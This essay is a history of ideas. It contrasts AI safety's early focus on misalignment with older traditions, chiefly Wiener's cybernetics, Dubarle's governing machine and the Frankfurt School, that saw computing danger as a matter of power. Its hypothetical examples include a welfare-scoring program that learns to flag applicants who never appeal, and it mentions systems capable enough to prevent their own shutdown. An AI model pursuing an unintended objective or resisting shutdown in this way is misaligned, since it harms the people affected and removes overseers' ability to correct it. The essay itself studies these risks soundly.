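# Earlier traditions that saw computing danger as a question of power, and what they show about the influence of a field's founders

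## Two kinds of computing danger and the claim that founders choose between them

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. In its early years, its researchers worried mostly that a very capable machine could act on goals its makers never intended and could not change afterwards. Starting in the 1940s, long before the field existed, mathematicians, philosophers, labor researchers and sociologists wrote about computers chiefly as instruments that would help employers control their workers and states control their citizens.

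Critics of AI safety often explain this difference by pointing to the field's founders. They argue that a field stresses the dangers that its founders' lives made them likely to notice. The older traditions can help test this explanation, because people with different lives had thought about the dangers of computing before the field began.

### One program, three dangers

Suppose a city welfare office buys a program that scores every benefits applicant for likelihood of fraud, and stops payment to anyone who scores above 70. The official in charge wants fewer claimants before an election, and lowers the threshold to 50 in districts that vote for the opposition. The program works perfectly, and the harm comes from the official. The applicants need a court, a journalist or a new mayor. This is a power danger, which is harm that arises because some people use machines to control, exploit or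 watch other people.

The program can also do harm under an honest official. Suppose the office has set the program to reduce the number of payments the office later has to dispute, and the program adjusts its own scoring as results come in. The number falls fastest when the program flags people who never appeal, such as those who struggle to read official letters. Nobody intended this, and thousands of people lose their income before anyone spots the pattern. An autonomy danger is harm of this kind, in which a machine acts on a purpose nobody wants and people cannot correct it in time. Its main form is now called misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and the goals its makers intended. The welfare case is mild because the office can switch the program off once it finds the fault. AI safety researchers worry about systems capable enough to prevent people from switching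 them off.

Harm can also occur when nobody cheats and the program has no hidden fault. A caseworker may overrule a score but must write a justification each time, and has forty files to close by Friday. The supervisor counts the overrulings. The ministry refers complaints to the vendor, who points to the contract, which requires whatever the ministry's auditors check. Applicants lose their payments under a practice that no one in the chain would defend. This is systemic domination, meaning control by a technical and administrative order as a whole, with no identifiable person in command. Replacing an official or improving the program would change little here. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had something like this in mind in 1968 when he asked how people could keep their freedom from "the control of anonymous powers" (Müller 2022, *The History of Digital Ethics*).

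Real cases seldom fit only one definition. Whether a system serves "a purpose nobody wants" depends on whom one counts, and an outcome that looks like an accident to the official may look to the applicants like the ordinary result of having no say. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, find a similar split between AI safety and AI ethics, the neighboring field that studies discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms from systems already in use. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective represented.

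One person can also hold both fears. Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organizations. In a 1950 passage quoted by Müller, he warned that machines "helpless by themselves" could let some people tighten their control over everyone else. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes his 1960 warning that machines themselves might come to dominate. So any comparison between traditions has to be about where each put most of its attention.

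### Where early AI safety put its emphasis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, did much to set the field's direction. Yudkowsky at first looked forward to superhuman AI but grew afraid of it in the early 2000s, and he later argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. Bostrom argued, in Roytburg and Miller's summary, that superintelligence could turn out so well or so badly that alignment research had to come first.

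In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a research agenda for people who build machine learning systems. It listed five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing the task), supervision of systems whose work people cannot fully check, safe exploration, and reliable behavior in unfamiliar conditions. All five concern a machine that does something its makers did not want, so the list leaves out the harm an owner could do with a machine that does exactly what he wants.

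The pattern held for some time. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes a young field organized around the prospect that an agent its designer cannot control would cause extinction, with value alignment as the main research problem. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that people in the field often treat work on bias, privacy and the private concentration of power as marginal to safety or outside it. They think this is a mistake and propose that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety.

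### Three strengths of the founder claim

The founder claim is that the backgrounds of a field's founders explain which dangers the field emphasizes. People who make this claim rarely say how much they think background explains, though the extent matters a good deal.

In the strongest form of the claim, the founders' backgrounds determine the field's emphasis, so Yudkowsky and Bostrom's field would have stressed misalignment whatever the technology looked like. In a more moderate form, background shifts the emphasis, and other founders with the same machines and the same arguments would have produced a field that gave more of its attention to power. In the weakest form, background affects only who joins. Readers of a web forum about rationality are more likely to join than union organizers, but arguments, money and evidence determine what the recruits then work on.

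"Background" also covers several different influences. People trained in software see programs do the wrong thing every day and may never have experienced political repression. Employment can make some fears risky to voice. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the editors of a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday*, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish about power. Politics, including views about where humanity ought to be heading, affects which losses a person considers the worst. Formative experience matters too; Müller treats the atomic bomb as a starting point for Wiener's critical view of technology. Demographic position, such as class, race, sex or nationality, affects which abuses a person has encountered firsthand. These influences can conflict within one person,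 such as a refugee mathematician working on a military contract.

### Who makes the claim about AI safety

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they now criticize, emphasize ideology. They group seven currents of thought under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of most of these look forward to technology that remakes or surpasses the human species. Effective altruists try to do the most good that evidence and reasoning allow, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a DAIR page that introduces their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.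 They add that people in the TESCREAL movement talk of "safety" to escape accountability while their systems centralize power.

Their most specific evidence for the founder claim concerns Bostrom. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two, Torres says that Bostrom belonged to the Extropian movement in the 1990s and that his first paper on existential risk defined the term in terms of transhumanism. Torres adds that Bostrom widened the definition a year later to include utilitarian considerations. If that is right, a founder's earlier commitments became part of the concept that the field later used to rank dangers, which is a closer link than a shared office or funder.

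In the same conversation, Torres divides the TESCREAL movement into "doomers" and accelerationists, who share a vision of a digital, space-faring future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. This division poses a difficulty for the claim, because the ideas the two camps share may explain why both think AI will decide humanity's future but cannot by themselves explain why only the doomers are frightened.

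In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total, and overtook ethics papers. About 11 percent of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought mistakes one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, for all of humanity. They also cite Gebru and Torres, and conclude that the omission follows from the field's intellectual roots.

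These counts are good evidence of what the field publishes but much weaker evidence of why. Silva and Oduro gave the models a definition of safety that already assigns most work on social bias to ethics. They acknowledge this and code the vocabulary of racial harm separately to get around it. Two of their other figures are a bigger problem for the founder claim. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3 percent) deal mainly with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so work on the dangers the founders feared most is scarce too. Among 4,226 papers in ethics, a field that grew out of studies of discrimination, just 27 deal mainly with surveillance and policing, although 949 deal with privacy. Conferences that favor results researchers can measure on a model might produce both gaps, whoever the founders were.

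More than half of those safety papers date from 2025, some two decades after Yudkowsky changed his mind. If the founders still influence the field's emphasis, other people must have passed it on. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how that could happen. They study an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, at four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and goes on reading the same forums after work. Roytburg and Miller measure how closed such circles are. In their co-authorship network for safety and ethics papers, 83.1 percent of ties join people in the same category.

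All this fits the weakest form of the founder claim well, but money could also explain it, with little connection to anyone's background. A rich donor who arrives after a field is founded can still set its priorities. Ahmed and colleagues also describe the large sums that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed to these causes in 2022.

### The rival view: the arguments did it

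Many people in the field would say this inquiry is irrelevant, because they stress misalignment after being convinced by an argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out its usual steps. As AI systems grow more capable, they act more like agents, taking long series of actions toward distant goals without supervision. Training can give an agent the wrong goal, either because the reward measured the wrong thing or because the agent learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training conditions. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so agents with very different goals will all tend to gather them, at people's expense. Each step may be wrong, but whether it is doesn't depend on the biography of the person stating it.

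Navaie (2026) also argues, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, that the danger deserves priority partly because researchers cannot test a system to the point of failure when the failure might be irreversible and civilization-wide. A 0.1 percent chance of failing, which would be excellent in most of AI, could conceal a catastrophe. Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, replies directly to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan points out that plenty of people accept the argument about AI without accepting transhumanism, and says the real disagreement is about facts. In Brennan's view, whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI may drive humanity extinct within 30 years, not on their philosophy.

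This reply seriously weakens the strongest form of the founder claim. It does less damage to the moderate form, because a sound argument can still owe its prominence to who happened to be listening. The appeal to irreversibility also covers more than misalignment. Existential risk, as Brennan defines it, includes a permanently curtailed future such as the dictatorship in Orwell's *1984*, and a regime that used machines to watch and police everyone might last a very long time. The concept therefore included power danger, yet early researchers gave most of their effort to misalignment. Perhaps they judged misalignment more likely, or thought that enough other people were already guarding against tyranny. The two sides disagree about whether such judgments came from evidence or from habits of mind.

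### What a comparison with history can test

If the founders' backgrounds caused the emphasis, then different founders would have led to a different emphasis. A proper test would need a second history with the same machines, the same arguments in circulation and the same money, but with a field started by, say, labor lawyers. Since nobody can run that experiment, the nearest substitute is to look at what other people who thought hard about computing danger feared.

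The substitute is imperfect because much else changed along with the people. A mainframe in 1970 could sort tax records but not make plans, so anyone writing that year, whatever their background, had better reason to fear the tax office than the computer itself. Müller makes the general point that "technology drives ethics". People also choose their subjects, and those who already fear surveillance are the most likely to found a field that studies it.

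How much a comparison can still show depends on the form of the claim. In the strongest form, background determines emphasis, so people with the same background should share the same fear, and a few clear exceptions would count against the claim. Mathematicians and programmers who feared power above all would show that technical training does not dictate a fear of autonomous machines. Testing the moderate form requires many cases and a judgment of degree. Testing the weakest form requires records of who joined a field and who stayed away, which histories of ideas seldom contain.

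The comparison covers five traditions. Cybernetics took shape in the 1940s, and Wiener published his book of that name in 1948. Critical theory, the social philosophy of the Frankfurt School, treated technology as a form of domination from the 1940s to the 1960s; Herbert Marcuse published *One-Dimensional Man* in 1964. The critics of computerization wrote mainly in the 1970s, and the best known of them, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. Labor scholars began studying machinery as a means of controlling work after Harry Braverman published *Labor and Monopoly Capital* in 1974. Surveillance studies grew out of research in the 1970s on the files that governments and credit agencies kept, and in a 1988 article Roger Clarke gave the field the word "dataveillance" for monitoring people through the records they leave. Wiener and Weizenbaum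 are the most useful cases for separating training from the rest of a person's background, because both had technical careers.

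## Wiener and cybernetics: who would control the machines

Norbert Wiener joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1919 and taught mathematics there for the rest of his career. During the Second World War he worked on a gunnery problem, which gave him the idea of control that became central to cybernetics. Before the bombing of Nagasaki, he was already wondering what effects it would have outside the army.

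### Steering by results

A shell takes so long to reach a bomber that the gunner has to aim at where the bomber will be. Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar interested in logic, described the problem in a 1948 newspaper article that the French group Pièces et main d'œuvre republished in *Règne machinal* (2021). The gun crew knows the type of aircraft, the course it has flown so far, and that the pilot has noticed the shooting. From this, the crew has to work out where he will most probably be a little later. Nobody can be certain, because the pilot can turn, but an aircraft of a given type can turn only so sharply, so the last few seconds of its flight are a fair guide to the next few.

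Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, traces cybernetics to the effort to control the anti-aircraft predictor, a machine that estimates where an aircraft will be and revises the estimate as new sightings come in. Wiener worked out a statistical theory for this kind of prediction. The predictor relies on feedback, which means that a system uses the results of what has happened to correct what it does next. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room, and a person does it when reaching for a glass of water. In cybernetics, "control" means steering of this kind.

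*The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) describes a small cart that Henry Singleton built at MIT to demonstrate feedback. Photocells on its left and right measured the light, and the difference between their readings turned the tiller, steering the cart toward a lamp. When the amplification was set too high, the cart overshot, corrected too hard, and swung from side to side in ever wider arcs. Patients with a certain injury to the cerebellum make similar swinging movements when they reach for a glass. A system with a clear target and a working motor can therefore still be out of control if it handles information about its own errors badly.

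"Control" also has its everyday meaning of one person's power over another, which the theory of feedback leaves out. An engineer can describe the cart completely without asking who put the lamp there, but Wiener came to think that engineers who ignored that question were fooling themselves.

### Whose hands

In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener's letter to a researcher at an aircraft company who had asked him for one of his wartime papers for a guided missile project. Wiener (1947) refused. He wrote that after Hiroshima nobody could assume that giving out scientific information was innocent. He argued that the atomic scientists had ended up putting unlimited powers into the hands of the people they least trusted to use them, and that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians. He knew that his refusal would stop nothing, since the company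 could get the paper some other way, but he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists."

Wiener wrote *Cybernetics* in Mexico that summer. The book mixed difficult mathematics with philosophy and was reprinted five times in six months, according to *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010). *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), a passage from the book, sets out what he feared for workers. An automatic machine, he argued, has most of the economic properties of a slave, without the cruelty, and anyone who competes with slave labor has to accept the conditions of slave labor. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm this way, since no laborer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions.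 Once it was complete, the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Wiener thought this would be a disaster if people judged the machines only by the money they saved, but that it did not have to be one.

At the end of the same passage, Wiener wrote that some of his colleagues hoped a better understanding of people and society would outweigh "the incidental contribution we are making to the concentration of power." Writing in 1947, he called this "a very slight hope." He added that power always concentrates in the hands of the most unscrupulous. He offered no evidence for this, and if he had believed it without exception, he would have had little reason to spend the next two years looking for trustworthy people to give his ideas to.

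Wiener looked for help mainly in the labor movement. One or two senior people in the CIO, an American federation of industrial unions, listened sympathetically but could take the matter no further. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the auto workers' union (Wiener, 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He explained that a leading corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic control equipment. He would have recommended a cheap, small, fast computer that took readings from photocells and thermometers, moved machinery through output shafts, and monitored the position of those shafts. It would lead to an automobile assembly line with no employees. He had turned the company down, but he expected others to have the same idea soon. He guessed that a crisis would arrive within ten to twenty years, or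 within two if a war took workers into the armed services and forced industry to replace them.

Wiener proposed that Reuther's union either help produce the machines itself and keep the profits for labor, or try to suppress the idea completely. He would support either choice, though a year earlier, in *Cybernetics*, he had written that suppression was impossible. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for an industrial group with a liberal and honest labor policy, but he admitted that he knew of none that was both honest and strong enough.

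This is an unusually clear example of a danger about power, because the assembly line in the letter works exactly as its designers intend, whoever owns it. What matters is who gets the profits and who loses the wages. The letter was less accurate as a forecast. Hong reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, so Wiener was right about the direction, but factories without workers did not appear when he predicted.

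### Dubarle's governing machine

In an article in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after *Cybernetics* came out, Dubarle imagined a computer that could govern. Hardly any computers existed yet, and Triclot notes that France had none.

Dubarle began modestly, with a machine that could collect figures on production and markets, combine them with an account of average human psychology, and work out what would most probably happen next. He asked why a state shouldn't extend this method to all its political decisions. Human affairs allow only probable answers, but the anti-aircraft predictor already produced answers of that kind. A chess machine could pick a good move without working out the whole game, which suggested that machines could also make favorable decisions, within limits. Dubarle then borrowed from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose theory of games treats conflicts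 of interest as contests between players who each look for the best strategy against the others. He argued that governing was such a game, although it had many players and incomplete rules.

The machine would transform the state's position. In Wiener's translation, the state becomes "the best-informed player at each particular level" (the French *avisé* is closer to "shrewd"), and it is also the only player that coordinates everyone else's decisions. Suppose a state grain office knows every farmer's harvest, storage and debts. A farmer holds back his wheat to wait for a better price. The office has foreseen this and releases its reserves in the week his loan falls due, so he goes bankrupt. His neighbors, who sold on the planned date at the planned price, do fairly well. Dubarle thought that such a state could force any other player, at any time, to choose between more or less immediate ruin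 and cooperation with the plan. It would not need violence, because it would only have to play the game better than everyone else.

Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. One obstacle was the volume of data. A deeper one was that forecasts about people are unstable, because the rules of the human game change during play, partly as players react to the results. Gallup had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election. Dubarle saw only two conditions under which forecasts would be stable. One was that most people understood so little of what was going on that skilled players could exploit them, and perhaps also try to keep them from understanding more. The other was that people had enough goodwill to leave decisions to one or a few privileged players for the sake of stability.

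Both conditions make people easier to predict, and neither requires a better machine. Dubarle called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but he did not derive it, and he seems to have missed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to the forecast. If a road authority knows that a third of drivers will heed a warning about a traffic jam, it can still predict the traffic after issuing the warning. His political point holds without the mathematics, though, because a ruler who depends on forecasts has a motive to keep the public ignorant or docile.

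Dubarle, a theologian, came to this fear by reading a book by a mathematician who already shared it. The fear did not make him an opponent of the new science. According to Triclot, he joined the cybernetics study circle formed in France in 1950, and in the early 1960s he sat on a committee of the French society for operations research, which applies mathematics to management and planning.

### Wiener's reply

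In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener quoted Dubarle's vision at length and then responded to it. In the 1954 edition, he wrote that the governing machine "is not frightening because of any danger that it may achieve autonomous control." He considered it far too crude for that, with less than a thousandth of a human being's independent, purposeful behavior. "Its real danger," he wrote, was that some people might use it to control the rest. He added that political leaders might also control people without the machines, through techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had produced them.

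Wiener set autonomy aside because the machines of his day could not "yet" take account of the enormous range of things that may happen in human life. He wrote that this weakness "saves us so far from being dominated." His "yet" and "so far" left room for a different answer if machines improved.

Wiener thought something like the governing machine was already running on both sides of the Cold War, made up of planners who applied game theory so mechanically that they had become like machines themselves. Later in the chapter he extended the idea to bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations. He argued that when an organization uses people as cogs, they are parts of a machine, and it matters little that they are flesh and blood. This is close to systemic domination, although Wiener never clearly separated it from a ruling group's deliberate use of machines.

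Although Wiener located the real danger in people, the same chapter also contains a recognizable account of misalignment. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw," a father uses a magic talisman to wish for a hundred pounds, and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener expected a decision-making machine to be just as literal if it could not learn. A machine that could learn, he thought, was more like the genie in the bottle, because nothing would oblige it to make the decisions its owners would have made, or even ones they could accept. He also wrote that if the designers of a chess machine that can learn have not fixed the rules as constraints, it "may change without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely.

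Readers who want to date Wiener's views need to know which edition they have. Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint of the 1954 text, describes large differences between the 1950 and 1954 editions. In 1950 Wiener said he was devoting the book to "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings," and he ended it with an attack on American leaders who, he thought, had copied the methods of the Communist Party and the Catholic Church without their beliefs. He called the FBI a worthy counterpart of the Soviet secret police. In 1954 he organized the book around the physics of probability and dropped most of that ending.

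Heims suspects that the publisher wanted a less political book at the height of McCarthyism, in the year of the hearings that declared the physicist Robert Oppenheimer a security risk. Wiener was busy with other projects and took little interest in the revision, though he must have agreed to it. If Heims is right, some of the apparent decline in Wiener's concern with power between 1950 and 1954 came from the political climate. Starting a comparison from the 1954 text would also understate how much his later, more technical warnings differed from what he wrote in 1950.

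### Machines too fast to correct

Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version of it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he attacked a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People who believed this also tended to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener replied that machines do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them dangerous as well as effective.

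His main evidence was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The program scored each possible move by adding up several weighted features of the resulting position, then played the move with the highest score. In a later book Wiener mentioned 9, 4 and 4 as possible weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, and 10, 3 and 2 as an alternative. In an invented example, one move gains two points of command and nothing else, while a second gains one point of command, one of mobility and two pieces. Under the weights 9, 4 and 4, the moves score 18 and 21, so the program plays the second. Under 10, 3 and 2, they score 20 and 17, so it plays the first.

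From time to time the program stopped playing, reviewed its past games to find the weights that best matched the ones it had won, and then resumed play with the new weights. Samuel, its author, had picked the features, but he did not know in advance what the final weights would be. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could clearly outplay Samuel.

Wiener thought people could probably work out what any machine was doing sooner or later, but that this might happen only after the machine had finished. Feedback helps only if the information arrives in time to act on it. Some patients with sound muscles cannot stand up because their nerves do not carry signals about the position of their limbs. Similarly, people who run a fast machine may have a working off switch but not learn in time that they should use it.

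His most ordinary example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may be bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the letter to Reuther the owner profits while the workers suffer, but here the owner himself is the victim. Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points by sacrificing the nation's survival.

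He concluded from these cases that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." He doubted that more intelligent machines would make this easier. Slaveholders had wanted slaves who were both clever and obedient, he wrote, but the two do not go together, as many Romans who owned Greek philosophers must have found out.

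Samuel answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* quotes his main argument, that a machine is "not a genie," does not work by magic and has no will of its own. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those by rules the programmer wrote. He said that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man."

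Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having a will, which Samuel was surely right to say his program lacked. The machinery in the bottle factory only carries out its owner's intentions, and doing so bankrupts him. Samuel also concedes a good deal with the phrase "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer may not see which subsidiary aims follow from his rules until the machine acts on them. Wiener argued in 1964 that although Samuel had in one sense built all of the program's intelligence into it, he should have had no trouble beating it if he had foreseen all its new habits.

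Samuel had a stronger case on the evidence. He was no expert at checkers, and as Wiener acknowledged, he learned to beat his program again with some instruction and practice. A program that outplays its author at a board game for a while is weak evidence that people could fail to stop a machine in time. Samuel held to his view, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. As an IBM employee, Samuel had some interest in reassuring people about computers, but that does not make his argument wrong. The dispute also shows that technical training settles little by itself, since both men understood how the program worked.

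### A change of mind or a change of weight

Wiener's changing view of the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler shows how far his thinking moved. In Butler's *Erewhon*, machines conquer humanity by using people as their organs. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that automation had made this metaphor an immediate problem, though he went on to discuss jobs and markets. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he told readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously. By 1960 he was criticizing people who dismissed Butler, and wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer as machines improved.

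Wiener did change his mind on one point, whether machines could escape human control. In a paper from about 1952, which Samuel's 1981 comments also quote, he held that the dangers of machines were not those of "an independent will" but only of "our own stupidities and shortcomings." He then thought machines were too simple to escape human control. By 1960 he thought some had already escaped the complete control of their makers, at least within a game.

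Wiener was still concerned with power in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He said in the preface that he was keeping the ideas of *The Human Use of Human Beings* and working them out in more detail. He borrowed the religious terms simony and sorcery for the sin of using automation for personal profit or to start a nuclear war. He also described the "gadget worshiper," an ambitious man who likes subordinates with no will of their own and is delighted to find that machines make even better ones. He wrote that such men exist under both capitalism and communism. Another attraction of machines is that people can shift blame onto them. Wiener compared this with putting blank cartridges in some of a firing squad's rifles, and expected the official who launched the last atomic war to ease his conscience in a similar way.

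The book also contains his fullest treatment of autonomy. He argued that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek its owners' goals unless they design it to. To do that they have to foresee every step, whereas people pursuing their own goals can adjust as they go. He thought a self-driving car should have a handle that lets the passenger take over before it hits a tree. Fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, help only against dangers that somebody has already recognized. For translation and medical diagnosis, he wanted mixed systems in which the machine offers possibilities and a person who understands the purpose chooses among them.

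Wiener had spent years on both kinds of danger, and in his discussion of war games he used the first to explain how the second comes about. Experts who assume that a nuclear war would do limited secondary damage look patriotic, generals keep their jobs, and missile companies keep an ideal market because their goods can be used only once. All these people have reasons to leave national survival out of the definition of victory. In terms of "The Monkey's Paw," they will ask for the money and forget to say that the son should live. The machine then does something nobody wants because people with their own interests chose its purpose.

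Even Wiener's plainest remarks on machine takeover put the responsibility on people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand. If they did so because people had failed to stay smarter than their machines, he said, it would be suicide and not assassination. He considered robots taking over the earth to be science fiction "unless people get the idea" of leaving everything to the machine.

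So Wiener mostly changed how much weight he gave each danger. He wrote in 1960 that machines had moved beyond physical power into a degree of thinking and communication, and that older assumptions no longer applied to them. The timing fits this explanation, since in 1954 he had written that the time was not yet ripe for a chess machine that learned, and by 1959 he could point to a checkers program that did. But he had described the learning machine as a genie before he had that example, so the program demonstrated an idea he already held. The arms race may also have influenced him, since his worst case in 1960 was a machine able to launch nuclear weapons. His 1960 article was a four-page piece for scientists on the technical consequences of automation. He was unlikely to set out his views on capitalism in it, so the lack of discussion of power there is weak evidence that he cared less about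 it.

His training, employer and wartime experience were the same in 1964 as in 1947, so they alone cannot explain why his emphasis changed, though they may well explain why he noticed so early that Samuel's program mattered.

### Chile and the Soviet Union

Wiener and Dubarle both expected that a center with more information would have more control over everyone else. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, tried to build a system that would do the opposite. In 1971 he began working for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile, which was taking over much of the country's industry. His project, Cybersyn, was meant to link factories by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software would look for unusual changes in their production figures. The software would warn the affected factory first, and the next level up would be told only if the factory didn't resolve the problem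 within a set time. Beer wanted workers to help run the system and decisions to be made as low in the hierarchy as possible.

This is feedback as Wiener described it, with many people making the corrections. But a minister can also use a factory's telexed request for help to identify which factory is failing, and only rules about who sees what, and when, prevent that. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, the government used the telex network to locate goods and trucks and keep supplies moving. The strikers could reasonably call this control, though its supporters could call it coordination. Cybersyn was still unfinished when the army overthrew Allende in September 1973, so nobody learned whether its rules would have kept working over time. Cybersyn shows that a cybernetic design can aim to spread power, but it is poor evidence that such a design succeeds.

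In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologists denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, although a state that planned its whole economy might seem likely to want a governing machine. Triclot reports that the French communist press treated cybernetics as a mystification from the United States. After Stalin's death in 1953, the official Soviet view gradually reversed, and cybernetics became a respectable aid to socialist planning. In his 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener listed Soviet institutes in eight cities from Leningrad to Tashkent, and judged the Soviets slightly behind the Americans in hardware and ahead of them in the theory of automation.

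Cybernetics was regarded first as capitalist trickery and then, within about ten years, as a tool of communism. The mathematics of feedback had not changed enough to explain the reversal, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a political program from the science itself.

Wiener criticized both Soviet society and his own for rigidity. In 1961 the Moscow journal *Voprosy Filosofii* published an article in which he argued that a society has to keep revising the standards by which it corrects itself. The editors printed it alongside a considerably longer article on its defects from a strictly Marxist standpoint. Wiener later explained that neither Marx nor Adam Smith could supply permanent standards, since both had written about an industrial world that no longer existed. He described his position as neither for nor against communism but against rigidity, and he thought an American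 journal would have received it almost as badly.

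## Critical theory: technology as a form of domination

Norbert Wiener's work on machines led him to worry about the people who would own them. The philosophers of the Frankfurt School, who drew on Marx, started by asking why societies rich enough to free everyone from want kept producing obedience. By the 1960s one of them was arguing that technology had itself become a way of ruling people.

### Reason as an instrument

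Max Horkheimer worked as a junior manager in his family's textile business before he studied philosophy. He became director of the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt in 1930 and led it into exile after the Gestapo seized its building in 1933. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, he argued in his early essays that much suffering came from the irrational way capitalism organized society, and that a planned socialist economy could put this right. But during his American exile he came to think that something had gone wrong with reason itself.

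In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) contrasted "subjective" with "objective" reason. Subjective reason finds the best means to a purpose and takes the purpose for granted. Objective reason, which he found in Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists, also judges whether the purpose is worth having by how it fits into a rational order of the world. He thought that subjective reason had gradually replaced objective reason, until reason had "become an instrument." The result is usually called instrumental reason. His essay *End of Reason* described it as equally indispensable in business and in modern war.

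Suppose a government wants to flood a valley for a reservoir. An instrumental reasoner can calculate how many trucks it will take to move the 4,000 inhabitants, and can weigh the lost harvests against the electricity gained. But when asked whether it is right to flood a town that has stood for 600 years, he can only consider what the town is useful for, such as tourism. He treats the inhabitants' claim that they have a right to stay as a strong preference.

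Horkheimer thought this left democracy defenseless. Many people had accepted human rights because they were useful for controlling governments and keeping the peace. If powerful economic groups later found a dictatorship more useful, nobody could give them a reason against it, except that it might harm them too.

Horkheimer overstated the loss. He admitted that reason "has never really directed social reality," so it is hard to see what protection people lost when it changed. Aristotle's rational order included slavery. And people who doubt that values are objectively true still argue about ends all the time, for instance by pointing out that two aims conflict or that nobody has asked who will bear the burden. Horkheimer could only credit one such doubter, Bertrand Russell, with "the courage of inconsistency" for condemning horrors anyway. A more modest claim holds up better, that an organization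 can reward people for reaching its goals and give nobody the job of questioning those goals.

Horkheimer and his colleague Theodor Adorno traced the trouble much further back in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they wrote in exile in the 1940s. According to the encyclopedia entry *Critical Social Theory*, they held that modern reason has its roots in the domination of nature, of other people and of one's own inner life. Their best-known illustration is Homer's story of the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus wants to hear the song, so he plugs his oarsmen's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The ship gets past, but the oarsmen hear nothing and Odysseus cannot act on what he hears.

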